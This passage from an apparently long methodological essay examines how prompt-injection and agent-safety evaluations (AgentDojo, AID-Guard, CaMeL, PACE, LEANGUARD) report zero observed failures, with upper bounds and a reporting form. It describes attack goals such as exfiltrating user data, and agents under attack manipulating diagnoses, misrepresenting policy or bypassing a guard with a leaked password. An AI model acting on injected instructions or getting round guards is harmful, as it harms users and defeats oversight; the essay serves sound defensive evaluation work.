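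Attack results depend heavily on the environment and the goal. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time. Attacks with one travel goal, booking the most expensive hotel in Paris and emailing out the user's personal details, never succeeded. If the correlation within goals were 0.3, the design effect would leave about 82 effective trials and a bound of 3.6%. All of these bounds also assume that the 27 goals are a random sample of what attackers want, although the researchers wrote the goals.

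The result of a test also depends on the wording of the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues compared models using a single attack text, which tells the agent to carry out the malicious task before the user's. They designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks, because a defence can easily stop any particular one. A test with one text is only one trial of how well the agent resists new texts, however many cases it covers. *PromptArmor* (2025) is somewhat stricter, since it counts the attacker's goal as achieved if any of four attacks achieves it.

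Readers also need to know which version of the benchmark a paper used. *SecOPD* (2026) lists 949 cases for version 1.2.1, and all 320 extra cases are in the workspace. They pair 40 tasks with eight new goals about stealing large amounts of data. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a US government version of the benchmark, added these goals, and the original project adopted them. Zero successes in 949 cases gives a bound of 0.32%, a third lower than before. But there are now 35 goals, so the bound with goals as the unit is still 8.2%.

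AgentDojo's scoring can miss partial harm. *AgentArmor* (2025) gives the example of an attack that tells the agent to forward all unread emails. The benchmark counts the attack as successful only if the attacker receives every email, so it records no failure when an agent forwards all but one. The scoring can also overcount failures. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) found that one Slack goal counts as achieved when the agent calls a certain tool, even if the defence stops the call from running.

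### AID-Guard's 864 episodes

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and services such as email or payments. The program allows only actions that match what the user approved, and checks them again just before the service carries them out. In one experiment, 864 attack episodes on AgentDojo led to no unsafe effects, which gives an upper bound of 0.35% on the rate of such effects.

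The 864 episodes cover two models and three versions of the approval rules, with 144 episodes for each combination. Each set of 144 consists of 48 pairs of a user task and an attack goal, with each pair run three times. The 48 pairs use only 16 different tasks and 12 different goals. The bound is 6.1% if each pair counts as one trial and 22.1% if each goal does.

Most of the 864 episodes probably didn't test the guard. In a separate run of 288 protected episodes, the models attempted a dangerous action in only 25. The guard prevented harm in all 25, so the upper bound on its failure rate in such episodes is 11.3%, even if the episodes are independent. If the models attempted dangerous actions equally often in the 864 episodes, about 75 of them tested the guard, and the bound is 3.9%.

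The results without the guard show the same problem. DeepSeek V4 Flash had one unsafe effect in 144 unprotected episodes. At that rate, it would have about a 37% chance of having no unsafe effects in another 144 unprotected episodes. Qwen3 Max had a larger difference, with seven unsafe effects without the guard and none with it, but each pair ran three times, so the seven could have come from only three pairs. If the guard did nothing, the chance that all three pairs would come out in its favour is 1 in 8. Tong and colleagues resampled whole tasks to allow for the repeats, and their 95% interval for Qwen runs from a reduction of 11.1 percentage points to no reduction.

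The DeepSeek agent also caused no unsafe effects in 144 episodes with Spotlighting, a much simpler defence that marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. The agent completed 41 of 48 ordinary tasks with Spotlighting but only 20 with AID-Guard. Looser approval rules in the 864-episode experiment raised the number of completed tasks to at most 26 of 48.

Tong and colleagues recognised that the models' own caution explained much of this result, so they also tested the guard without relying on the models to misbehave. They took 44 sequences of harmful actions and submitted them directly, as if an attacker had complete control of the agent. All 44 caused harm without the guard and none did with it, while the guard allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests. In another test, they told Qwen to carry out the same 44 sequences:

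| Defence | Sequences that caused harm, of 44 |
|---|---|
| None | 42 |
| CaMeL | 38 |
| Spotlighting | 29 |
| Progent | 14 |
| AID-Guard | 0 |

These tests have about a twentieth as many trials as the 864-episode experiment, and their nominal bound is 6.6%. They are still better evidence that the guard works, because nearly every trial would have caused harm without it. They don't estimate how often a real attack would succeed.

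### Nine claims side by side

Four other papers report zero results from very different tests. *CT0* (2026) tested guards with two fixed attacks on each of 32 AgentDojo tasks. One guard, which searches for fixed text patterns, stopped all 64 attempts. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) trained a small Llama model to follow its developer's instructions more reliably, and reports an attack success rate of 0.00 on the easiest AgentDojo tasks. In *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker adapted its attempts against a guard that checks each tool call, and succeeded on none of 30 targets. *GRAD* (2026) ran attacks on an undefended agent to check whether they worked, and none of the 20 in the workspace did.

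The table compares these results with those of AID-Guard and Khurdi's study of damaged databases. These examples are not a representative sample of the literature. The nominal bound treats every trial as independent.

| Source and wording | Failures / trials | One trial | Nominal bound | Bound by task or goal | Trials the wording needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues: "no observed unsafe effects across 864 frontier episodes" | 0 / 864 | Attack episode | 0.35% | 22.1% (12 goals) | 864 |
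| Tong and colleagues: "blocked all 44 submitted attacks" | 0 / 44 | Sequence sent to the guard | 6.6% | At least 22.1% (at most 12 goals) | 44 |
| Tong and colleagues: "completed without a duplicate effect" | 0 / 80 | Interrupted payment or email | 3.7% | 52.7% (4 kinds of test) | 80 |
| Tong and colleagues, on Spotlighting: "0/144 unsafe-effect result" | 0 / 144 | Attack episode | 2.1% | 22.1% (12 goals) | 144 |
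| *CT0*: "blocks both attack families" | 0 / 64 | Attacked task | 4.6% | 8.9% (32 tasks) | No number is enough |
| *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*: "0.00" | 0 / 330 | Attacked task | 0.90% | At least 8.2% (at most 35 goals) | 59,914 |
| Li and colleagues: "succeeds on 0/30 out-of-authority targets" | 0 / 30 | Search against one target | 9.5% | 9.5% (30 targets) | 30 |
| *GRAD*, no defence, workspace: "0.00" | 0 / 20 | Attack run | 13.9% | 25.9% (10 tasks) | 59,914 |
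| Khurdi: "No Task Fails Every Time" | 0 / 5 | Pairing of model and task | 45.1% | At least 45.1% | No number is enough |

The last column is based on a literal reading of each claim. A claim about the tested episodes needs only those episodes as evidence, so Tong and colleagues' phrase "no observed unsafe effects" is accurate as a description of their tests. A printed rate of 0.00%, if read as a claim about new cases, means a rate below 0.005%. Supporting that claim takes 59,914 independent trials without a failure. No number of trials can support a universal claim, such as CT0's or the one in Khurdi's title, but the text of both papers makes the narrower meaning clear.

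Any of these results would need 2,995 independent attacks without a success to support the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 new attacks succeed. Even the 864 episodes are far too few.

### Kaur's audits of test suites and developers' documents

Kaur checked eight widely used evaluation suites, mostly collections of prompts for chatbots. Seven have at least the 299 items needed to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 100, while the smallest, XSTest, has 250. None has the 2,995 needed to exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000, and the largest has 2,100. A model that fails at a rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of showing no failures on the 313 prompts of another suite, StrongREJECT.

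Size alone doesn't make a suite suitable. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that check whether a model refuses too often, so a model could score perfectly on them and still answer harmful requests. The 2,100-item suite, a subset of SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, which don't test how a model acts. Kaur includes both because people cite them to support the same kind of deployment decision.

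Kaur's conclusion is more favourable to existing tests than much of the criticism of them. Most of these suites are large enough for zero observed failures to be informative about harms that occur about once in 100 prompts, but they are too small for rare and catastrophic harms.

Developers' documents often don't give enough information for this calculation. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and cases tested. That result is probably the Claude 2 result discussed earlier, four in 328 prompts. None of the nine documents reported how strongly the trials depended on one another.

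A reader can't calculate an upper bound from a rate of 0% without the number of trials, but can sometimes recover that number from other results in the same table. The study of system prompts reports attack success rates of 4.24% and 0.91% for two other versions of its model, and rates of 24.85%, 31.82% and 28.18% for completing the user's task under attack. All five match whole numbers of cases out of 330, which is where the table's denominator comes from. The study gives intervals for the two non-zero attack rates but none for 0.00. The ends of those intervals also match whole numbers of cases out of 330, which suggests that the study used a bootstrap. A bootstrap would have given the zero rate an interval of no width.

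### When a paper only compares defences

A researcher might reasonably object that a paper about a new defence is meant to show that one defence works better than another on the same attacks, not to certify an agent for deployment. Such a comparison can take far fewer trials than ruling out a small failure rate.

CT0's results are good evidence for such a claim, even when counted by task instead of by attack. Without a guard, 16 of 64 attacks succeeded. Each task had two attacks, so at least eight tasks were affected, and the pattern-matching guard stopped the attacks on all of them. If the guard had no effect, the chance that eight affected tasks would all have better results with it is 1 in 256.

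But the same experiment can't show that the pattern-matching guard is safer than every alternative. Another guard, based on CT0's own model, let two attacks through. If the two guards were equally good and the attacks independent, there would be about a 25% chance that both successful attacks would be against the second guard. With that guard, the agent completed 22 of 32 ordinary tasks, compared with 23 when unguarded. The pattern-matching guard cut the number of tasks completed under attack from 42 to 18 of 64. A buyer who compared only attack rates would choose the pattern-matching guard, even though it interfered more with the agent's work.

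The comparison works only if attacks succeed often enough without the defence. In GRAD's check, attacks on the undefended agent never succeeded in three of AgentDojo's four environments, and succeeded only once in 70 runs overall. A defence tested on those attacks could hardly have improved the result. GRAD confirmed that the agent received the malicious text in every run, so the attacks failed because the agent didn't follow it. *AEP* (2026) had a similar problem when it compared ways for agents to communicate. In one test, no privacy leaks were observed with any method, so that measure couldn't distinguish between them.

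An agent can also avoid attacks by doing very little. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 and reported no successes with the standard instructions. The transcripts showed that the agent often put off financial actions when the request was vague. The researchers therefore added an instruction telling the agent it had enough information to act. This gave the attacks a better chance to succeed and made the comparison between defences more useful.

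*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows how a paper can support a comparison between two versions of a defence even when their results differ only slightly. It tested CaMeL, which restricts what an agent can do with untrusted data, on tasks shared by several agents. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own copy, and 0.0% when the copies also tracked data passing between agents. The fall from 0.2% to 0.0% would be weak evidence by itself, but the researchers traced every attack that still succeeded against the separate copies to the same flaw in how agents passed data, and they built the final version to remove that flaw. GPT-5.5 had a 0% attack success rate with no defence, but the researchers warn against calling it robust on that basis, since stronger attacks may succeed.

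A comparison of defences applies only to the attacks tested, and a ranking based on fixed attacks may be wrong for attackers who adapt. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of generated ones. Results on AgentDojo can show that a defence did better against its attacks, but calling the defence secure is a claim about the failure rate and needs evidence for that claim.

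### Zero by construction

There is better reason to expect zero failures from defences that make the unsafe action impossible, such as enforced file permissions. Testers of such a defence look for mistakes in the program that enforces the limit or in how the company installed it, so the rule of three is the wrong way to judge the result.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which rules allow this kind of guarantee. The program has to detect a violation before the action happens, using only the proposed action and what has happened so far. It also needs enough memory to keep track of the rule, and correct answers to any questions the rule depends on. A daily limit on transfers to each recipient qualifies, as does a rule that the agent sends nothing after the user withdraws access. A rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation doesn't qualify, because the program can't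 determine when the payment goes out whether the confirmation will follow, and it can't take the payment back afterwards.

A rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients is harder to enforce. A program can check the recipient against a list, but something has to judge whether the text contains personal information. If a language model does this, it will sometimes be wrong, so the guarantee becomes statistical. Ray shows that testers can calibrate the judge to keep its rate of missed violations below a chosen level, although sometimes only by blocking everything. This assumes that violations in deployment resemble those used for calibration, which may not hold if an attacker rewrites the email to fool the judge. The agent may also respond to a block by trying something else, so results from runs without the guard may not predict what happens with it.

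Even an exact rule protects only the routes that the program controls. Tong and colleagues listed 39 items that could matter in their test system, including passwords, network routes and service addresses. They confirmed that 20 were properly protected and the other 19 didn't apply. They point out that this check can't find a route missing from the list. If a company leaves a working password where the agent can read it, the agent can use it to bypass the guard, and the number of attacks the guard has blocked doesn't measure that risk.

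The guarantee also depends on what the user approved. In the first AgentDojo experiment, Tong and colleagues gave AID-Guard the benchmark's list of correct actions as the approved list. This is a fair test of enforcement, but it leaves out the mistakes that people or software would make when writing such a list for a real task.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) uses formal proofs to verify a guard for agents that use tools. In one set of tests, 289 attacks succeeded despite the guard, although it let through no calls that would have changed stored data. In 127 of the medical cases, it hadn't let through any tool calls. The successful medical attacks included recommending an expensive drug, manipulating a diagnosis and ignoring an allergy. In customer service, agents misrepresented company policy or sent abusive messages. A guard on tool calls can't stop harm that the agent causes through what it writes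 to the user, so the zero applies only to unauthorised changes to data.

The proof must also cover the version the researchers tested, and Li and colleagues state that theirs doesn't for PACE. It applies to a strict version in which the final action always keeps the protections the guard has checked. All their experiments use a more permissive version, which can restore an authorised action after one of its checks proposes a block, or repair an action without checking the result again. The 30 unsuccessful searches are therefore ordinary evidence about the permissive version, with an upper bound of 9.5% if they are independent. A company that wants the guarantee has to install the strict version, and can't assume that its agent will complete as many tasks as the permissive one did.

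When these conditions hold, the number of trials matters less than what they cover. Tong and colleagues made 13 altered requests or records, each with one thing wrong, such as a substituted password or a changed recipient. The system caught all 13. The zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of 20.6% on the failure rate, but that number means little here because the alterations were chosen to target particular checks, not drawn at random from a population of attacks. Whether every check had a test is more useful to know. If the program always responds to the same request in the same way, repeating one of these tests 1,000 times would add little.

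Tong and colleagues also used a computer to search two simplified models of the system, one with 199 states and 1,375 transitions, the other with 312 states and 7,192 transitions. The search covered every possibility up to a fixed number of steps and found no violations. This rules out errors in those models within that limit, but it doesn't cover many users acting at once or differences between the models and the real program.

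Repeated trials are still useful where timing can change the result. In 30 tests, Tong and colleagues told the payment company Stripe to confirm and cancel the same payment at almost the same moment. The cancellation won every time, and nobody was charged, so the tests never showed what happens when the confirmation wins. Separate tests covered confirmed payments, but without a competing cancellation. If the races were independent, the confirmation could still win up to 9.5% of the time, so a team relying on this guard should force the confirmation to win and test that case directly.

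## Reporting a result of zero failures

The study of system prompts reports 0.00 without stating the number of trials, so readers have to work it out from other percentages in the same table. Including the number would have taken only a few characters. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) lists missing statistical tests among the flaws that audits often find in widely used agent benchmarks.

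### A form with eleven fields

A team can give readers most of what they need in eleven short entries. The right-hand column shows example entries for an invented study of the folder-tidying agent.

| Field | What to report | Invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The event the team counts, fixed before testing | Within 30 minutes, the agent deletes or tries to delete a file that the requester didn't ask it to remove |
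| Population | What the tasks represent and how the team chose them | 240 requests drawn at random from those that one company's staff sent in March 2026 |
| Unit of trial | What counts as one trial, for each claim | One run, for these requests; one request, for new ones |
| Count and denominator | Failures and scored trials, as whole numbers | 0 failures in 1,188 runs on 240 requests |
| Runs per task | Number of runs, and whether each starts afresh | Five, each on a fresh copy of the folders |
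| Excluded runs | Number and reason | 12 of 1,200, because the file server was down before the agent's first command |
| Upper bound | The bound and its confidence level | 0.35% for these 240 requests (95%, one-sided) |
| Bound by cluster | The bound with related trials counted as one | 1.7% for a new request (95%, one-sided) |
| Sensitivity | Share of known failures caught, and the positive control | The scoring script caught 100 of 100 planted deletions; last year's agent failed on 11 of the 240 requests |
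| Restarts | Earlier attempts, and what changed | One: the previous version made a wrong deletion, so the team changed the agent and drew new requests |
| Claim | The exact statement the team makes | The agent fails in at most 1.7% of runs on new requests from the same population |

The bounds are higher than the basic formula would give because they allow for the restart and for failures the script might miss. Before testing, the team planned for at most two attempts. It gave each attempt a 2% chance of certifying an agent whose failure rate is above the bound, and kept the remaining 1% for the script's sensitivity. After 100 detections out of 100, the team can be 99% confident that the script catches at least 95.5% of wrong deletions. The bound for a new request is then

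$$\frac{1-0.02^{1/240}}{0.955} \approx 1.7\%$$

Without those allowances, it would be 1.2%. Neither figure depends on how similar the five runs of a request are, because each request counts as a single trial.

The team's first draft of its abstract might have said:

> Our agent completed 1,200 file-management runs with 0% violations, showing that it is safe to use without supervision.

The data support this instead:

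> We observed no wrong deletions in 1,188 scored runs on 240 requests sampled from one company's staff. For new requests from the same population, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.7% (95% upper bound).

At 1,000 requests a month, a failure rate of 1.7% would mean 17 wrong deletions, so this test can't justify unsupervised use. The agent may be much safer than that, but the team would need to test more requests to show it.

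If space is short, the team should cut the bounds before the restarts or the excluded runs, because readers can calculate the bounds from the other entries but can't find out about attempts the team didn't mention.

### Kaur's longer template

In July 2026, Kaur proposed a 22-field template for developers to complete for each model and each kind of harm. About half of the fields match the short form, including the trial unit, the exact counts, the two bounds and the claim.

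The template has no fields for excluded runs, restarts or the share of failures that the scoring misses. A developer could fill in every line without mentioning 50 crashed runs or nine failed attempts. The lack of a field for missed failures is surprising, because Kaur argues that more sensitive scoring can let a benchmark detect a rare harm when the number of prompts is fixed.

Several of the extra fields are useful only for particular purposes. The smallest detectable effect and the chance of detecting it matter when a paper compares two models. The threshold for deployment depends on how bad a mistake would be and how likely the model seemed to be unsafe before testing. A paper can leave the threshold to whoever decides on deployment, since two companies may reasonably apply different thresholds to the same counts.

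To fill in the claim, the developer picks from a list that Kaur calls the claims ladder. Each claim needs a certain number of independent trials without a failure. These are the numbers when an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one:

| Claim | Unsafe model fails 1 in 100 | Unsafe model fails 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| An upper bound on the failure rate | Any number | Any number |
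| The odds that the model is unsafe fall by half | 138 | 13,862 |
| False certification probability is below 5% | 299 | 29,956 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 46,049 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 92,097 |

The invented study has 240 independent requests, which is enough to support only the top two rows of the left column and the top row of the right column.

Kaur is too optimistic in writing that a laboratory already has all the data the template needs. If no trial failed, the laboratory has to estimate the correlation between related trials from other data. The template also requires the laboratory to report how often a known unsafe model fails the test, and how results change when someone rewords the prompts or uses new kinds of attack. The laboratory may need new runs for all of these.

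The hardest field to fill in is how often an acceptable model fails the test. To measure this, the team needs a model it already knows is acceptable, and if it could reliably identify one, it would have less need for the test. The team may have to report an upper limit on this rate instead.

This works well for a strong attack campaign. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models, and 20 independent campaigns against an acceptable model all fail. The upper bound on the acceptable model's rate is then 13.9%, and one unsuccessful campaign against a new model provides at least 3.1 bits of evidence. The campaign would provide 3.3 bits if the acceptable model's rate were exactly zero, so uncertainty about that rate makes little difference.

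Comparing an acceptable model with an unsafe one works badly on a fixed list of prompts where the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 trials. To show that the acceptable model fails at most half as often, the team would need 5,990 trials without a failure on that model alone. A paper that uses such a list should leave the comparison field blank and report the upper bound on the failure rate, which doesn't require a second model.

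In the template's final field, the developer states whether the harm may be too rare for any affordable test. Under the same assumption about acceptable models, 100,000 clean trials don't even halve the odds that a model is unsafe if the unsafe rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur wants the developer to say so and name the other evidence it relies on. Agent papers can include this in the claim field. If a company can tolerate only one wrong deletion in a million requests, the invented study should state that its test can't show the agent meets that limit.

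### What existing norms ask for

Medicine has the most direct advice. According to Colombi and colleagues, the 1995 paper by Eypasch and colleagues on surgical complications recommends reporting an upper bound for any complication that has not yet occurred. Jovanovic and Zalenski gave similar advice in emergency medicine in 1997, recommending exact intervals and simple rules such as the rule of three. These are researchers' recommendations, so they don't by themselves oblige anyone to report a bound.

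The US standards agency, NIST, has a voluntary draft guide, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the draft on 30 January 2026 and requested comments by 31 March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still citing the draft.

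According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for each test item as well as totals, and qualify their claims. The draft also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

A team could follow all of this and still report a useless error bar, because a standard error calculated from the spread of its results is zero when no run fails. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to run each task several times and report how much the results vary within each task, but that variation is also zero when every run passes. They also ask for the severity of failures, which doesn't help when there are none.

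NIST published a second guide, AI 800-3, as a finished report in February 2026 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It compares ways to calculate accuracy and its uncertainty. NIST summarises the main advice as choosing an explicit statistical model and disclosing its assumptions. This is good advice for a clean record, but the methods need changes. The simplest one also gives a standard error of zero when there are no failures. The most complex one, a generalized linear mixed model, also estimates how difficult each question is. With no failures, the usual way of fitting this model pushes the estimated failure rate ever closer to zero without settling on a value. A team with a clean record should use the exact bound or add a prior.

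The International Network's guidance does not cover interpreting results, testing agents, red-teaming or measuring how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it has no rule for zero failures from an agent. It does recommend that evaluators check automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, which is sensible in general but not enough here. If an agent fails once in 1,000 runs, a representative sample of 200 transcripts has an 82% chance of containing no failures. A sample without failures can't show whether the scoring would catch one, so the team also needs to test the scoring on planted failures.

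The same guidance points to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter, developers must show that their evaluations have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. The form's entries on sensitivity, population and runs would help a developer argue for each of these. But the three requirements don't specify which number a developer should report when it sees no failures.

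### Objections to reporting a bound

The form sets no minimum number of trials, so teams with small budgets can still use it. A team with $10 can run 20 tasks at 50 cents each and, if it sees no failures, report an upper bound of 13.9%, but it can't claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The International Network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. Printing the bound at least shows readers how much evidence is lost by running a cheaper version.

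A small team that reports an upper bound of 13.9% on its failure rate will look worse than a competitor that reports only "0%", even if both ran the same number of tasks. If reporting the bound is voluntary, the more careful team is at a disadvantage, which is a good reason for journals and conferences to require the bound from everyone.

Readers will also mistake the upper bound for an estimate of the failure rate, and a hurried buyer may conclude that an agent with ten times as many clean trials is ten times safer. Better wording won't fully prevent this, but reporting "0%" for both agents would hide the fact that one was tested more. Papers should print the count beside the bound, as in "0 of 100 (upper bound 3.0%)", and shouldn't rank agents by their bounds.

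A harder objection is that a bound gives false precision when the test population is wrong. If the team had written the 240 requests itself, the 1.7% bound would apply to a population that nobody has defined or sampled from. In that case, the team should report the 0.35% bound for the tested requests, explain how it wrote them, and give the 1.7% bound only as what would follow if they were a random sample. Leaving out the bounds wouldn't solve the problem, because a reader who applies the bare 0% to new requests makes the same assumption. Two significant figures are enough, since extra digits make the false precision worse.

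This objection is right when attackers can adapt. A bound from a fixed list of attacks doesn't belong in an abstract about security, because readers will take it as a limit on what an attacker can achieve. The abstract should instead give the count and name the attacks.

Teams can also split or combine trials to get a better figure. Suppose an agent fails in 1 of every 100 runs on all kinds of task, and the team runs 20 kinds 50 times each. It will see about ten failures in total, but each kind has a 61% chance of showing none, so about 12 of the 20 kinds will have no failures. The abstract could then truthfully report "no failures in 12 categories of task". The upper bound on the failure rate for each of these 12 is 5.8% if the team treats it as a separate test, and 11.3% after correcting for all 20 kinds.

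Combining trials can be just as misleading, for instance if the team counts runs in which the agent had no file to delete. Stating the population and the unit of trial, as the form requires, makes this easier to notice, but a team can still choose both after seeing the results.

### Preregistration, shared logs and outside testers

A team that preregisters its study publishes the plan before testing. Kaur wants developers to register the kinds of harm they will look for, the failure rate the test should detect, how they will sample, and which results would lead to which decisions. They then can't quietly change how they define failure or group tasks. If each attempt also needs its own entry in a public register, readers can count the restarts.

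Preregistration doesn't guarantee a good report. Bracciale and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan for the network agents, and planned to give an exact or Wilson interval for the probability of damage. Their pilot tables give Wilson intervals for the share of tasks completed, but the next column lists a damage-free rate of 1.00 with no interval, even where there were only four runs. Preregistration also doesn't correct a test population that is unlike deployment, or scoring that misses failures.

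Shared logs would let researchers combine small studies. If ten teams each test the same version of an agent 100 times without a failure, each has a bound of 2.95%, but together they have 1,000 trials and a bound of 0.30%. The teams must define failure the same way, and the combined bound applies to their mix of tasks. If all ten teams used the same 100 public tasks, the bound for a new task would still be 2.95%. The logs therefore need to include the task, agent version and result for every run, and the reason for any exclusion.

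Pooling results makes an agent look safer than it is if teams publish only their clean records. Suppose 20 teams each run 100 trials of an agent that fails 1% of the time. About seven of them will see no failures. If only those seven publish, a reader who combines their 700 clean trials will calculate an upper bound of 0.43%, less than half the true rate. With a public register of studies, the reader could see that 13 were missing.

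Full transcripts also let other people look for failures that the original team never defined. Princeton researchers checked transcripts from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, against a list of rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which the final accuracy scores alone wouldn't have revealed. They therefore recommend treating releasing transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating an agent's safety.

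Publishing transcripts reveals the tasks, and developers may then train on them. One compromise is to publish the results with a code for each task, computed from its text, and give the transcripts only to approved researchers. Identical tasks would have identical codes, so anyone could check whether two studies shared any tasks.

Outside testers can keep their tasks private, and they have less to gain from a clean record. Kaur argues that no statistical method can remove a developer's conflict of interest, and that independent evaluators should judge whether a test's design can support the claim. Kaur judges that existing programmes, such as those of METR and the UK AI Security Institute, do more to test whether safety holds up against new kinds of attack than to ensure enough trials or a realistic mix of requests. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure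 Testbed for Model Assessment* that NIST's new programme for testing models on hidden data will start with image analysis. It therefore won't yet help measure how often an agent deletes the wrong files.

Outside testers can miss failures too, as the partner company that built Anthropic's cybersecurity tests did. A developer could also hire several testers and publish only the best result. If five testers each run 100 trials of an agent that fails 1% of the time, there is a 90% chance that at least one will report zero failures. The public register therefore needs to include outside tests as well, with an entry for each tester before the first run.
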